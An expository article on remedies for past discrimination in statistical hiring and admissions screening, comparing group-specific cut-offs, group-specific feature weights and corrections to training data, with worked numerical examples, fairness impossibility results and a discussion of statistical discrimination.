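# Choosing a fairness remedy by the source of the bias: group-specific thresholds, feature weights and training data in hiring and admissions

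## What can be adjusted, and where does past discrimination enter a prediction?

Employers and colleges often screen applicants with statistical models, which use facts such as grades, test results and work history to predict how well each applicant would do. They then interview or admit the people with the highest predictions. Algorithmic fairness, a field that spans computer science, economics, law and philosophy, studies when these procedures treat groups unfairly and what to do about it. Most proposed remedies change the cut-off for a group, the weight of each fact in the prediction, or the data used to train the model.

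Suppose instructors marked down the coursework of students in group B for years, so these students left with lower grade averages than their classmates in group A despite learning as much. An employer or graduate school that now screens on grades will disadvantage B even if nobody there is prejudiced, because the instructors' prejudice is already in the grades. The employer or school could lower the cut-off for B, give grades less weight for applicants from B, or try to correct the grades themselves. A lower cut-off works if the instructors took the same amount off everyone in B, because applicants within B keep their order. It cannot restore that order if only some instructors marked B down.

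### From features to a decision

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe a hiring committee that knows two things about each applicant, a college grade average and an interview score. The committee also has records of past hires, with their average performance review after two years on the job. It fits a straight-line rule to those records:

score = w₁ × grade average + w₂ × interview score

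It then hires everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off, which it sets to fill the available places. The grade average and the interview score are the features. The performance review is the label, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. w₁ and w₂ are the feature weights.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two algorithms, a difference it says people often overlook. The screener turns an applicant's features into a score, and the trainer builds the screener from past cases. A cut-off is applied to the score and does not change how the score is calculated, whereas feature weights are part of the screener. Training data affect applicants only through the trainer, which will produce a different screener if someone corrects the labels, adds missing people or changes how much each past case counts.

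The cut-off is the easiest of these to change. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) derive group-specific thresholds after training, so an institution can leave a complicated training process alone. Once it has used past data to choose the thresholds, it needs only each applicant's score and group. Because it uses no other information at this step, moving a threshold cannot change the order of two applicants in the same group. Barocas and colleagues call the approach crude because it adjusts decisions only by group membership and ignores whatever might explain why two similar-looking candidates deserve different treatment.

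Writers use "reweighting" for two operations. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) uses it for changing feature weights, describing a college that "re-weights" each feature according to how much it reveals about students from a given group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-weighting among the controls for bias in collected data, where the term usually means changing sample weights, meaning how much each past case counts in training. If a file holds 900 people from A and 100 from B, a sample weight of 9 on every case from B makes the two groups count equally. Training may then produce feature weights that differ from the earlier ones, but they will be the same for A and B unless the model also takes group into account.

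Deleting group membership from the data achieves little. In a model that scores résumés for a programming job, the age at which someone began to program correlates with gender, so the model can recover some of the deleted information. But long programming experience is also a sign that someone is suited to the job, and a firm that removes every such feature that correlates with gender loses accuracy.

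### Four criteria and why they conflict

Fairness criteria test a model's results. The table gives invented results for 200 applicants, sorted by how they would actually have performed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well, selected | 40 | 24 |
| Would do well, rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Would not do well, selected | 10 | 14 |
| Would not do well, rejected | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

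The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome of interest, is 50% in A and 30% in B. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The employer doesn't meet this requirement, because it selects 50 people from A and 38 from B. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the people who would do well. The employer selects 40 of 50 such people from A and 24 of 30 from B, which is 80% in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal selection rates among the people who would not do well. The employer selects 10 of 50 from A and 14 of 70 from B, which is 20% in both groups. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same actual outcome rate in every group. If we treat "selected" and "rejected" as the two values of a score, calibration fails, because 80% of the people selected from A would do well, compared with 63% of those selected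 from B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that an employer can satisfy parity by selecting carefully from group A and carelessly from group B, as long as it selects the same percentage of each, and that even a perfect predictor violates parity when base rates differ. But Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that equalized odds depends on a reliable record of the true outcome, which institutions do not always have. This weakness is serious if past discrimination distorted the record. Bargh advises checking whether base rates differ before imposing parity.

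A little algebra shows why the employer cannot tidy up the table. Write p for a group's base rate, T for the share of its good performers whom the employer selects, and F for the share of the others whom it selects. Then:

selection rate = F + p × (T − F)

Under equalized odds, T and F are the same in both groups. The gap in selection rates is therefore the difference in base rates times (T − F), which is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, the 12 points in the table. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if T = F, and when T = F, the employer's selection is no more accurate than a random draw.

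Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for calibration. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups among people with the good outcome, and likewise among people without it. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This is because a calibrated score averages to the base rate p in each group. If people with the good outcome average m₁ in both groups and the others average m₀, then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ in each group. If the base rates differ, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives m₁ − m₀ = 1, so everyone with the good outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

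The theorem explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. The entry also gives Green and Hu's objection that calling a conflict among statistics an impossibility of fairness confuses statistical measures with fairness itself.

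Barocas and colleagues point out that their version of the proof of this conflict does not cover a calibrated score combined with a yes-or-no decision derived from it. An employer can keep a calibrated score and still reach equal opportunity through group-specific thresholds, but equal scores then no longer lead to equal decisions. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) traces a misconception about incompatible criteria to this practice of applying calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions.

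Calibration is also the criterion that an institution is most likely to meet without trying, because ordinary training tends to produce it whenever the features reveal group membership. Barocas and colleagues found that a standard model predicting incomes from US census data was calibrated across race and sex, up to a small error. A vendor's proof of calibration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has dealt with past discrimination. If managers understated B's performance, the score may be perfectly calibrated to their understated ratings.

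Researchers have proposed dozens of further criteria, but Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist can settle whether a model is fair. They treat a criterion as a comparison between the two groups' averages of some function of an applicant's features, such as whether the model selects that person. Each criterion then corresponds to a direction in a space of functions, and the difference between the groups corresponds to an arrow in that space. A criterion holds if the arrow has no component in that criterion's direction. A finite list always leaves some directions unchecked, so if the groups' features differ at all, some further criterion fails. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates, a case that the older theorems exempt.

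The result rules out certifying fairness by checklist, but the criterion that fails may be a comparison nobody has reason to care about. There is still room for a reasoned choice of criteria to suit the people affected, which Matsui Smola and Smola recommend. A second result in the paper bears more directly on remedies. For a yes-or-no decision, T − F cannot exceed the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the gaps in T and F, divided by the difference in base rates. In the table, T − F equals this bound: (0.12 + 0) / 0.20 = 0.60. So if base rates differ, an employer that removes all group information from its features, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes all their power to predict. When Matsui Smola and Smola trained several published methods for making features fair, on two datasets about incomes and one about reoffending, every method stayed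 below the bound, most of them well below it.

None of these criteria shows where a disparity came from. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only the outcome, the prediction and the group, including their own, cannot distinguish situations with different underlying causes. Two employers with identical tables of these three variables may therefore need different remedies.

### Five routes into the prediction

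Past discrimination can change the quality that the institution cares about. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of college applicants whose applications may be weaker on average because their schools had fewer resources. If those schools taught them less, predicting lower first-year grades for them is not an error. Whether the college should offset the gap anyway is a moral question.

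In other cases the quality is intact but a feature misstates it. Examples include marked-down coursework and a recommendation letter from a biased teacher. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives a hiring example, in which using days worked in the past three years as a sign of job stability will underrate women who took maternity leave.

Labels can be biased in the same way. If managers rate B's work too harshly, a model trained on performance reviews predicts that harshness as well as performance. A firm might switch to a more objective measure, such as sales closed, but customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others. Barocas and colleagues regard bias in the label as especially serious because it is certain to distort the prediction of what the employer wanted to know, whereas bias in a feature may not.

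Past discrimination also affects who appears in the training data, and the resulting selection bias does not always hurt the group that was discriminated against. An employer has performance records only for the people it hired. If its managers used to demand more from B than from A, the employees from B are an unusually strong selection, and a model trained on their records may favour applicants from B. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect for judges who apply a stricter standard to Black defendants before trial. The Black defendants these judges release are lower-risk than the white defendants they release, and an algorithm trained on past releases will learn that difference.

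Finally, training data with sound labels and no skewed selection can still include too few members of B. The trainer then mostly fits the pattern in A, and the model misjudges applicants from B wherever a feature predicts the outcome differently for them. For example, minority groups are underrepresented in the technology industry and so in any training data drawn from it. An overall error rate of 5% can hide very poor predictions for such a group.

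Published lists of the sources of bias differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts seven classical sources and says that their remedies are not interchangeable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses four: historical, measurement, representation and omitted-variable bias. Both include historical bias, which is too broad a category for choosing a remedy. *Data Governance* classifies Amazon's hiring tool this way, as a case in which the data accurately recorded an unjust world. But injustice may have lowered people's skill or only the record of their skill, and a remedy that suits one case can be wrong for the other.

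Adriaensen and colleagues describe how the bias arose and use that description to train the model, instead of forcing the model to meet a chosen fairness criterion. The description might be, for example, the probability that a member of the group who deserved a "yes" was recorded as a "no". On synthetic data with known biases, this improved both fairness and accuracy, as measured on the unbiased labels. The method's weakness is that the probability has to come from knowledge of the field, or from a subset of cases for which both the biased and the correct record exist. If the trainer has to estimate the distortion and the classifier together, several solutions fit the data equally well, and some of them may be biased.

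### Splitting a gap into its parts

Suppose an employer finds that its model predicts lower performance for B than for A. Rambachan and colleagues offer an accounting identity for that gap. Let Y be the true outcome and Δ the measurement error, so that the recorded outcome is Y + Δ. Let ε be the estimation error for a group: the model's average prediction minus the group's actual average recorded outcome. Then:

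gap in average predictions = (E[Y | A] − E[Y | B]) + (E[Δ | A] − E[Δ | B]) + (ε(A) − ε(B))

Here E[Y | A] is the average of Y in group A. The three brackets are the differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. In an invented example, a model predicts average performance ratings of 70 for A and 60 for B on a 100-point scale. The prediction for A is right. Employees in B merit an average of 67, but managers record 62, and the model, which has few cases from B to learn from, predicts 60. The 10-point gap is made up of 3 points of real difference, 5 of biased rating and 2 of poor estimation.

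Work on the algorithm can remove the last two parts by using a better measure of the outcome and better training data. Rambachan and colleagues argue that the real difference calls for policy that acts earlier, before people are screened. According to results they summarise, an employer that still wants to select more people from B for the sake of equity should change the selection rule and leave the prediction unchanged, because constraints on the prediction may discard useful information. They concede that these results rest on assumptions and that many screening decisions lack a precisely defined outcome.

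A distorted feature has no separate term in this identity. If the model ignores group membership, marked-down grades pull B's average prediction below B's actual average, and the gap appears as estimation error. If the model uses group membership, it can close the gap by raising every prediction in B by the average effect of the markdown. But if only some instructors marked B students down, those students remain underrated and the rest of B becomes overrated. These errors don't appear in the identity because they cancel out in the group average.

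### A running example

Numbers make the differences between these routes exact. The following model is a special case of the one in Garg and colleagues. True skill q follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in group A and group B alike. The employer cannot observe q. It observes a grade average g and the result t of a work-sample test, a short trial of the tasks in the job:

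g = q + noise with variance 0.25

t = q + noise with variance 0.5

The noise in each measure is also normal, averages zero, and is independent of skill and of the other measure's noise. The best prediction of skill is the average q among all applicants with the same g and t, which works out as:

score = (4g + 2t) / 7

These feature weights come from precision, which is one divided by the variance. Grades have a precision of 1/0.25 = 4 and the test has a precision of 1/0.5 = 2. Before opening an application, the employer knows that skill averages 0 with variance 1, and this knowledge has a precision of 1. The precisions total 7, so grades get a weight of 4/7, the test 2/7 and this knowledge 1/7. A noisier measure should move the estimate less, so the test, with twice the noise variance of the grades, gets half their weight.

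The remaining seventh of the weight goes to the average of 0, which pulls every estimate towards the middle. An applicant with 1.4 on both measures gets a score of 1.2, because results that high are usually partly due to luck. The order of applicants also depends on which of their two results is higher. Someone with grades of 1.5 and a test result of 0.9 scores 1.11, while someone with grades of 0.9 and a test result of 1.5 scores 0.94.

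Scores vary less than skill, with a variance of 6/7 and a standard deviation of 0.926. A cut-off of 1.0 lies 1.08 standard deviations above the mean and selects 14.0% of applicants, whose true skill averages about 1.47. These figures are the same for A and B, so the selection satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and the score has the same meaning in both groups. If changing a single assumption about B opens a gap, that assumption is the cause.

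Garg and colleagues allow the noise in a feature to have a different mean or variance in each group. If the noise in B's grades has a negative mean, the result is feature bias, the uniform markdown of the opening case, and an employer that knows the size of the markdown can add it back. If the noise has a larger variance, the result is differential informativeness, which means that B's grades provide less information about B's skill, and correcting their average cannot make up for that.

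## When does a different cut-off for one group undo the discrimination?

Instead of adding a markdown back to B's grades, an employer can lower B's cut-off. This works if and only if discrimination changed B's scores by a strictly increasing function. This means that an applicant's score on file depends only on the score they would have had without discrimination, and is always higher when that score is higher.

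The proof is short. For an applicant from B, write s for the undistorted score and h(s) for the score on file. Let c be the cut-off that the employer would have applied to undistorted scores. Because h is strictly increasing,

s > c exactly when h(s) > h(c)

So if the employer applies the cut-off h(c) to the scores on file, it selects the same people from B that it would have selected without the discrimination. The employer needs to know only h(c), not how the discrimination changed scores far above or below it. It also repeats any mistakes it would have made using the undistorted score, since that score was never a perfect measure of skill.

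A different cut-off for group B cannot correct scores that reverse the order of applicants within the group. Suppose two applicants from B should have scored 1.1 and 0.9 but were recorded as 0.6 and 0.8. With the correct scores and a cut-off of 1.0, the employer would take only the first applicant. With the recorded scores, any cut-off low enough to admit the first applicant also admits the second.

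### A uniform markdown

In the running example, the score is (4g + 2t)/7, and a cut-off of 1.0 selects 14.0% of each group. Suppose instructors take 0.5 off the grade average of everyone in B. Every score in B then falls by 4 × 0.5 / 7 = 0.286. If the employer keeps its cut-off of 1.0, an applicant from B needs an undistorted score above 1.286 to pass, and only about 8% have one. Lowering the cut-off for B to 1.0 − 0.286 = 0.714 selects 14.0% of B again, and they are the same people who would have passed without the distortion.

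The effect of the common cut-off would show up later in the employees' performance. The people it selects from B have an average true skill of 1.71, compared with 1.47 for those from A, because people from B had to meet a higher standard. The people from B whom it wrongly rejects have an average true skill of 1.13.

If the number of places is fixed, every place B loses goes to A. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 280 places, an employer using the marked-down scores would have to lower the common cut-off to 0.869 to fill them, and would take 174 people from A and 106 from B. Cut-offs of 1.0 for A and 0.714 for B would restore the intake to 140 from each group.

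Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, use a case like this to answer the common objection that separate cut-offs hold people to different standards. In their example, a firm selects résumés with a model that predicts appraisal scores, and unconscious bias has lowered the appraisals of everyone in one group by about the same amount. A single cut-off on the recorded scores then requires higher actual quality from that group. They conclude that even someone who wants only formal equality of opportunity, with every applicant judged on merit alone, has reason to accept different cut-offs, but only if the bias follows this very specific pattern.

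A different cut-off no longer undoes the discrimination if the example changes slightly. Suppose half the students in B had instructors who took off a full point and the other half had fair instructors, so the average markdown is still 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.762, the employer again selects 14.0% of B. But out of 1,000 applicants from B, it selects 103 who had fair instructors and 37 who did not, when it should have selected 70 of each. The selection rate is right, but 33 of the 140 places go to the wrong people.

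Even a distortion that keeps B's grades in order can change the order of B's scores, because the score also includes the test. Suppose instructors moved each B student's grade average halfway to the overall average of 0. Without the distortion, an applicant with grades of 1.5 and a test result of 0.9 would score 1.11, and one with grades of 0.9 and a test result of 1.5 would score 0.94. With it, both score 0.686, and no cut-off can separate them. To correct this, the employer would have to double B's grades or their feature weight for B.

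An employer that does not know the size of a uniform markdown could choose the cut-off that gives B the same selection rate as A. This finds 0.714 in the running example, but only because skill has the same distribution in both groups. If the distributions differed, the employer would adjust for the real difference in skill as well as the markdown. Weerts and colleagues observe that most published threshold methods pick the cut-offs that predict best while meeting demographic parity, without modelling the bias.

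### Distorted records of who did well

Discrimination can also reach the score through the model's training data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, imagine a fair world that nobody can observe and a biasing process that turns its data into the recorded data. They assume that this process depends on nothing about a person except their group and true outcome.

Take label bias first. Suppose managers record a share u of B's good performers as poor and a share v of B's poor performers as good. An applicant from B whose true chance of doing well is p then has

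recorded chance = (1 − u) × p + v × (1 − p) = v + (1 − u − v) × p

This is a straight line that rises with p as long as u + v is below 1. If managers misrecord 30% of B's good performers and none of the poor ones, the recorded chance is 0.7p. An employer that wants people with a true chance above 50% should set B's cut-off at 35%.

For selection bias, suppose the file includes a share k₁ of B's good performers and a share k₀ of the poor ones. The odds of a good outcome are the chance of doing well divided by the chance of not doing well, and Bayes' theorem gives

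recorded odds = (k₁ / k₀) × true odds

If the file has all of B's poor performers but only half of its good ones, true odds of good performance of 1 to 1 become recorded odds of 1 to 2. A true 50% chance of good performance then looks like 33%, so 33% is the right cut-off for B.

Both functions are strictly increasing, so correcting every score in B would leave the ranking within B unchanged. Favier and colleagues point out that the correction therefore amounts to choosing different thresholds. This result depends on their assumption about the biasing process, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If managers were harsh only towards part-time workers in B, u would vary within the group and the order could change. The formulas also describe a model that uses group membership. A model that does not use it blends the records of A and B, and its scores for B may not keep the true order.

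Sometimes the data can rule out a supposed history. Favier and colleagues invented the following records, which show how many people with each degree had a good outcome.

| Degree | Men with a good outcome | Women with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

Label bias cannot explain the whole gap between the men's and women's recorded base rates, at least if we treat these small samples as exact. Random recording errors among the men would have left a few good outcomes in the bachelor's row or a few bad ones in the doctorate row. There are none, so the men's records must be right and their base rate is 45/63, or 71%. The women's bachelor's row contains no good outcomes, so nobody recorded poor performers as good. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a good outcome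 on file, so at most a third of the women's good outcomes were recorded as bad. Their true base rate is therefore between 27% and 41%, below the men's 71%.

The same table could also result from biased records. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's in every row, as we would expect if men and women with the same degree were equally likely to do well but managers had recorded a third of the women's good outcomes as bad. A cut-off of 60% for men would then correspond to 40% for women, and women with a master's degree would pass along with the men.

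Favier and colleagues warn that several thresholds can fit the same data. In another of their invented datasets, the records show good outcomes for 10 of 30 women with a bachelor's degree, 10 of 30 with a master's and 20 of 30 with a doctorate, compared with 10, 20 and 20 of 30 men. If men and women have the same true base rate and label bias explains the gap, that rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. At 67%, the women's records fit if managers recorded a third of their good outcomes as bad, and a woman with a bachelor's degree has a true chance of 50%. At 33%, they fit if managers recorded a sixth of the women's bad outcomes as good, and the same woman's chance is 20%. An employer that wants a true chance above 40% would set the women's cut-off at a recorded rate of 27% in the first case and 50% in the second. Only outside knowledge of how the managers kept their records can show which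 is right.

Selection bias can also leave a demographic parity gap in the file even when the model is fully corrected. Suppose half of B's applicants have an 80% chance of doing well and the other half have a 20% chance, giving B the same 50% base rate as A. A file with all of B's poor performers and half of its good ones includes 60% of the stronger applicants and 90% of the weaker ones, so the stronger applicants make up only 40% of B's records. A model that predicts each applicant's chance correctly will average 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% for B on this file, against 50% for A. There is no gap among all applicants, so an employer that lowered B's cut-off to close the gap in the file would overcorrect. Label bias does not cause this problem, because it leaves the mix of applicants in the file unchanged.

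### The best rule under a fairness criterion

An employer may want to meet a fairness criterion while losing as little accuracy as possible, without trying to correct a particular distortion. The best rule in this case too is often a separate cut-off for each group.

Let R be the best possible estimate of an applicant's chance of doing well, given all the features and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that an employer who has R and the group can discard the features. For any selection rule that uses the features, the employer can substitute one that finds the applicant's R and group, draws at random the features of someone with the same R and group, and applies the original rule to those features. Because R already contains everything the features reveal about the outcome, the new rule selects the same shares of good and poor performers in each group, with the same accuracy.

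Under demographic parity, the best rule is a cut-off within each group, because a swap could improve any other rule. Suppose the employer selects someone from B with a 60% chance of doing well and rejects someone from B with a 70% chance. Exchanging the two raises the expected number of good performers without changing B's selection rate. Under equal opportunity, the employer must select a certain share of B's good performers, and it does so with the fewest poor performers by selecting those with the highest chances first. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, extended the result to a very wide class of performance measures. They showed that an optimal rule with a cut-off within each group always exists for these two criteria, and also for equal selection rates among people who would not do well.

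Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because it sets two conditions, and one cut-off per group may not meet both. In that case, Hardt and colleagues give a group two cut-offs. The employer selects everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and holds a lottery for the people in between. If the model predicts better for A than for B, the lottery worsens decisions about A until they are no better than those about B. Weerts and colleagues object that this may help nobody in B, but accept that it can be defensible when places are limited and a place lost by A goes to B. A uniform markdown does not require a lottery. In the running example, the lower cut-off for B already reproduces the undistorted decisions, which satisfied equalized odds.

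Predictive parity requires that the same share of the selected people do well in every group, and the best rule under this criterion can be perverse. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proved that the best rule is still a threshold for each group, but that the threshold may be an upper limit, so that the institution selects the people below it. In one simulation, a bank earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. It has 20,000 applicants from a group with a repayment rate of 39% and 2,000 from a group with a rate of 60%. Without a fairness constraint, it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 30%, and 51% of borrowers in the larger group repay, compared with 63% in the smaller.

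Predictive parity requires the bank to close that gap. Raising the larger group's repayment rate would mean turning away many profitable borrowers, so the bank does best with a rate of 56% for both groups. But 60% of the smaller group would repay even if the bank lent to everyone in it. To get down to 56%, the bank refuses the applicants in that group who are most likely to repay, those with a chance above 84%, and lends to the rest. This reversal disappeared when Baumann and colleagues made the two groups the same size.

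Favier and Calders give an example from college admissions. A college admits women more strictly than men, so a larger share of the women it admits succeed. It could equalize the shares by lowering the women's cut-off, or by admitting a few women who are sure to drop out. The second option needs fewer extra places, so a college that only wants to meet the criterion with as few extra places as possible will prefer it. They prove that for criteria of this type there are always some populations and some measures of performance for which every optimal rule passes over better candidates for worse ones in the same group. Such a rule cannot restore the order that discrimination disturbed, even if it meets the fairness criterion.

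### Thresholds against more elaborate methods

Many researchers assumed that such a simple method must be inferior, and they developed others that alter the training data or constrain the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that assumption on about 11,000 models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as predicting income and employment, and a survey of health-care spending. For each census task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.

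Earlier comparisons had two flaws. They often gave the competing methods different underlying models, so a fairness method could seem better only because its model was better. They also compared thresholds that equalized error rates exactly with methods that did so only roughly, and a looser requirement reduces accuracy less. To address the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt took each finished model, including those trained for fairness, and chose the group-specific thresholds that maximized its accuracy with no fairness requirement. This showed how good its underlying score was. They then adjusted the most accurate model's thresholds to meet equalized odds to varying degrees.

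Those thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method. Such methods can therefore be useful, but in these cases they helped by improving the score, while the thresholds still set the level of fairness. One of the strongest alternatives took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

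The result concerns only data in tables, not text or images, and thresholds are not optimal in some known theoretical cases. None of the tasks is a hiring or admissions decision. The choice of data is a weakness across the field. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that most studies rely on COMPAS and two other standard data sets, on income and credit. Thresholds also produce decisions, not better scores. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) found that Cruz and Hardt's method did very well on yes-or-no decisions about who has public health insurance, but poorly when they judged its output as a score, which a human reviewer might want to see.

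For past discrimination, the main difficulty is that Cruz and Hardt measured both accuracy and fairness against recorded outcomes. Recorded outcomes are a reasonable standard when they come from a census question about employment, but less so when they are a manager's ratings. Suppose managers misrecord good performers in B at random, as Favier and colleagues assume. The model that best predicts the records then still ranks B correctly, and a threshold is still the right tool, but an employer relying on the records may choose the wrong threshold. In the table of 200 applicants in the previous section, the employer selected 24 of B's 30 good performers and 14 of the 70 others, which satisfied equalized odds. If managers had recorded a third of B's good performers as poor, the records would show that the employer selected 16 of 20 good performers and 22 of 80 poor ones. The selection rate among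 apparent poor performers would be 27.5% in B and 20% in A. An employer trying to equalize that rate would raise B's cut-off, even though its decisions already satisfied equalized odds.

If managers misjudged some people in B more than others, the model that most accurately predicts their judgments also reproduces their errors. It therefore ranks people within B incorrectly, and a different threshold for B can't correct that ranking.

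To measure how much the choice of labels matters, Defrance and colleagues used a rare dataset that has both people's guesses about how 856 school students would do and the students' actual results. They trained models with various fairness methods on the guesses, then scored them against both the guesses and the results. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the usual finding, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that did best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may contain some bias of their own. Still, a ranking of methods by their accuracy on biased labels, including one that puts thresholds first, could change if the methods were scored against what people actually achieved.

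## When must features be weighted differently for different groups?

Suppose only some instructors marked down students in B. A quarter of the students lost 2 points from their grade average and the rest lost nothing, so the average penalty is 0.5, the same as in the uniform case. The employer knows the average penalty but not which students lost points. If it adds 0.5 to every grade average in B, it still underrates the students who were marked down by 1.5 and overrates the others by 0.5.

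B's grades are then right on average but less informative about any one student. The remaining errors have a variance of 0.25 × 1.5² + 0.75 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ordinary noise in grades adds 0.25, for a total of 1, four times the noise variance in A. This gap between the groups is called differential informativeness, and an employer that wants the most accurate score has to give grades a smaller weight in B.

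### Two applicants who change places

In the running example, the precision of grades falls from 4 in A to 1 in B. The test and the employer's prior knowledge keep their precisions of 2 and 1, so the total falls from 7 to 4:

score in A = (4g + 2t) / 7

score in B = (g + 2t) / 4

For B, g includes the 0.5 that the employer added. Grades count twice as much as the test in A, but half as much in B. The change can reverse the order of two applicants from B:

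| Applicant from B | Grades | Test | Score with A's weights | Score with B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

If the employer scores both applicants with A's weights, no group-specific threshold can admit the second without also admitting the first, whose expected skill is lower.

B's weights give the smallest average squared error of any straight-line rule, whatever the noise's distribution. When the penalty is either 2 points or nothing, a curved rule could do slightly better, because grades far below a test result suggest a biased instructor. The figures below assume normally distributed noise with the same variance, which makes the straight-line rule the best of any kind.

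With A's weights, the correlation between score and true skill in B is 0.816. B's own weights raise it to 0.866, compared with 0.926 in A. The rest of the gap comes from information that the biased instructors destroyed, and no choice of weights or cut-offs can restore it.

Suppose the employer selects 14.0% of B, the same share as in A, whichever weights it uses. With A's weights, it would set B's cut-off at 1.13, and the people selected from B would have an average true skill of 1.30. With B's weights, the cut-off would be 0.94 and the average 1.38, compared with 1.47 in A. If B had 1,000 applicants, switching from A's weights to B's would replace about 30 of the 140 people selected.

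An employer that trains one model on everyone and leaves out group membership gets weights between A's and B's. These weights work better for B when B makes up a larger share of the training data. If B makes up half the data, the correlation in B is 0.860, almost as high as with B's own weights. If B makes up a tenth, it is 0.832.

### Better weights can select fewer people

Correct weights do not necessarily get more people from B hired. At a cut-off of 1.0, A's weights select 17.0% of B and B's own weights select 12.4%, compared with 14.0% of A. Under A's weights, much of the noise in B's grades counts as skill, which spreads B's scores out and pushes more of them above a high cut-off, whereas B's own weights pull doubtful cases towards the average.

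The chance of selection at each level of skill shows who gains and who loses:

| True skill | A | B, with A's weights | B, with B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 68% | 61% |

The people no longer selected under the new weights are mainly those of modest skill whom the old weights overrated. But highly skilled applicants from B also become less likely to be selected, and their chances were already lower than those of equally skilled applicants from A. The most accurate score, used with a common cut-off, therefore fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The employer could still equalize the selection rates by lowering B's cut-off on the new score to 0.94.

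The effect is larger if the employer has only grades. Predicted skill is then 0.8g in A and 0.5g in B. A predicted skill of 1.0 requires grades of 1.25 in A but 2.0 in B, and these cut-offs select 13.2% of A and 7.9% of B. With only one feature, changing its weight cannot change how applicants rank within B, so a separate cut-off on grades for B has the same effect as a new score.

The higher bar for B is uncomfortable because B is the group that suffered the discrimination. B's bar of 2.0 includes the added 0.5, so it is 1.5 in grades on file, still above the 1.25 required in A. If instructors had instead taken 0.5 off everyone in B, the correct bar in grades on file would have been 0.75. The average penalty is the same in both cases, but an accurate employer sets B's bar above A's in the first and below it in the second. A student who lost 2 points would have needed an undistorted grade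 average of 3.5 to pass the higher bar. Accuracy can justify that bar only in the sense that the last person selected from each group has the same expected skill.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists reached this result long before machine learning. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, trace it to Phelps (1972) and to Aigner and Cain (1977), who studied wages in a competitive labour market. In their theory, employers pay two groups differently if test scores, résumés and references reveal more about skill in one group than in the other, even though employers care only about skill and know that it has the same distribution in both. Economists call this statistical discrimination because the pay difference comes from a problem of inference and requires no hostility.

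Better information raises a group's average pay because it helps firms match workers to tasks. Suppose a firm has a demanding job that suits only skilled people and a simple job that suits everyone. If it cannot tell who is skilled, it will put some people in the wrong job, where they produce less. Competitive firms pay for expected output, so the group's average pay is lower. Escudé and colleagues connect this to a theorem David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. If one group's observable traits are less informative in Blackwell's sense, no firm pays that group more on average, and at least one pays it less. Some pairs of groups cannot be ranked this way, and then each group is paid more on average than the other at some firms and less at others.

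In the running example, the average score is 0 in both groups, so the employer doesn't underrate B as a whole. It hires a smaller share of B because the cut-off is above the average and B's scores are less spread out than A's. With a cut-off of −1.0, which turns away only the weakest applicants, the employer would hire 87.6% of B and 86.0% of A.

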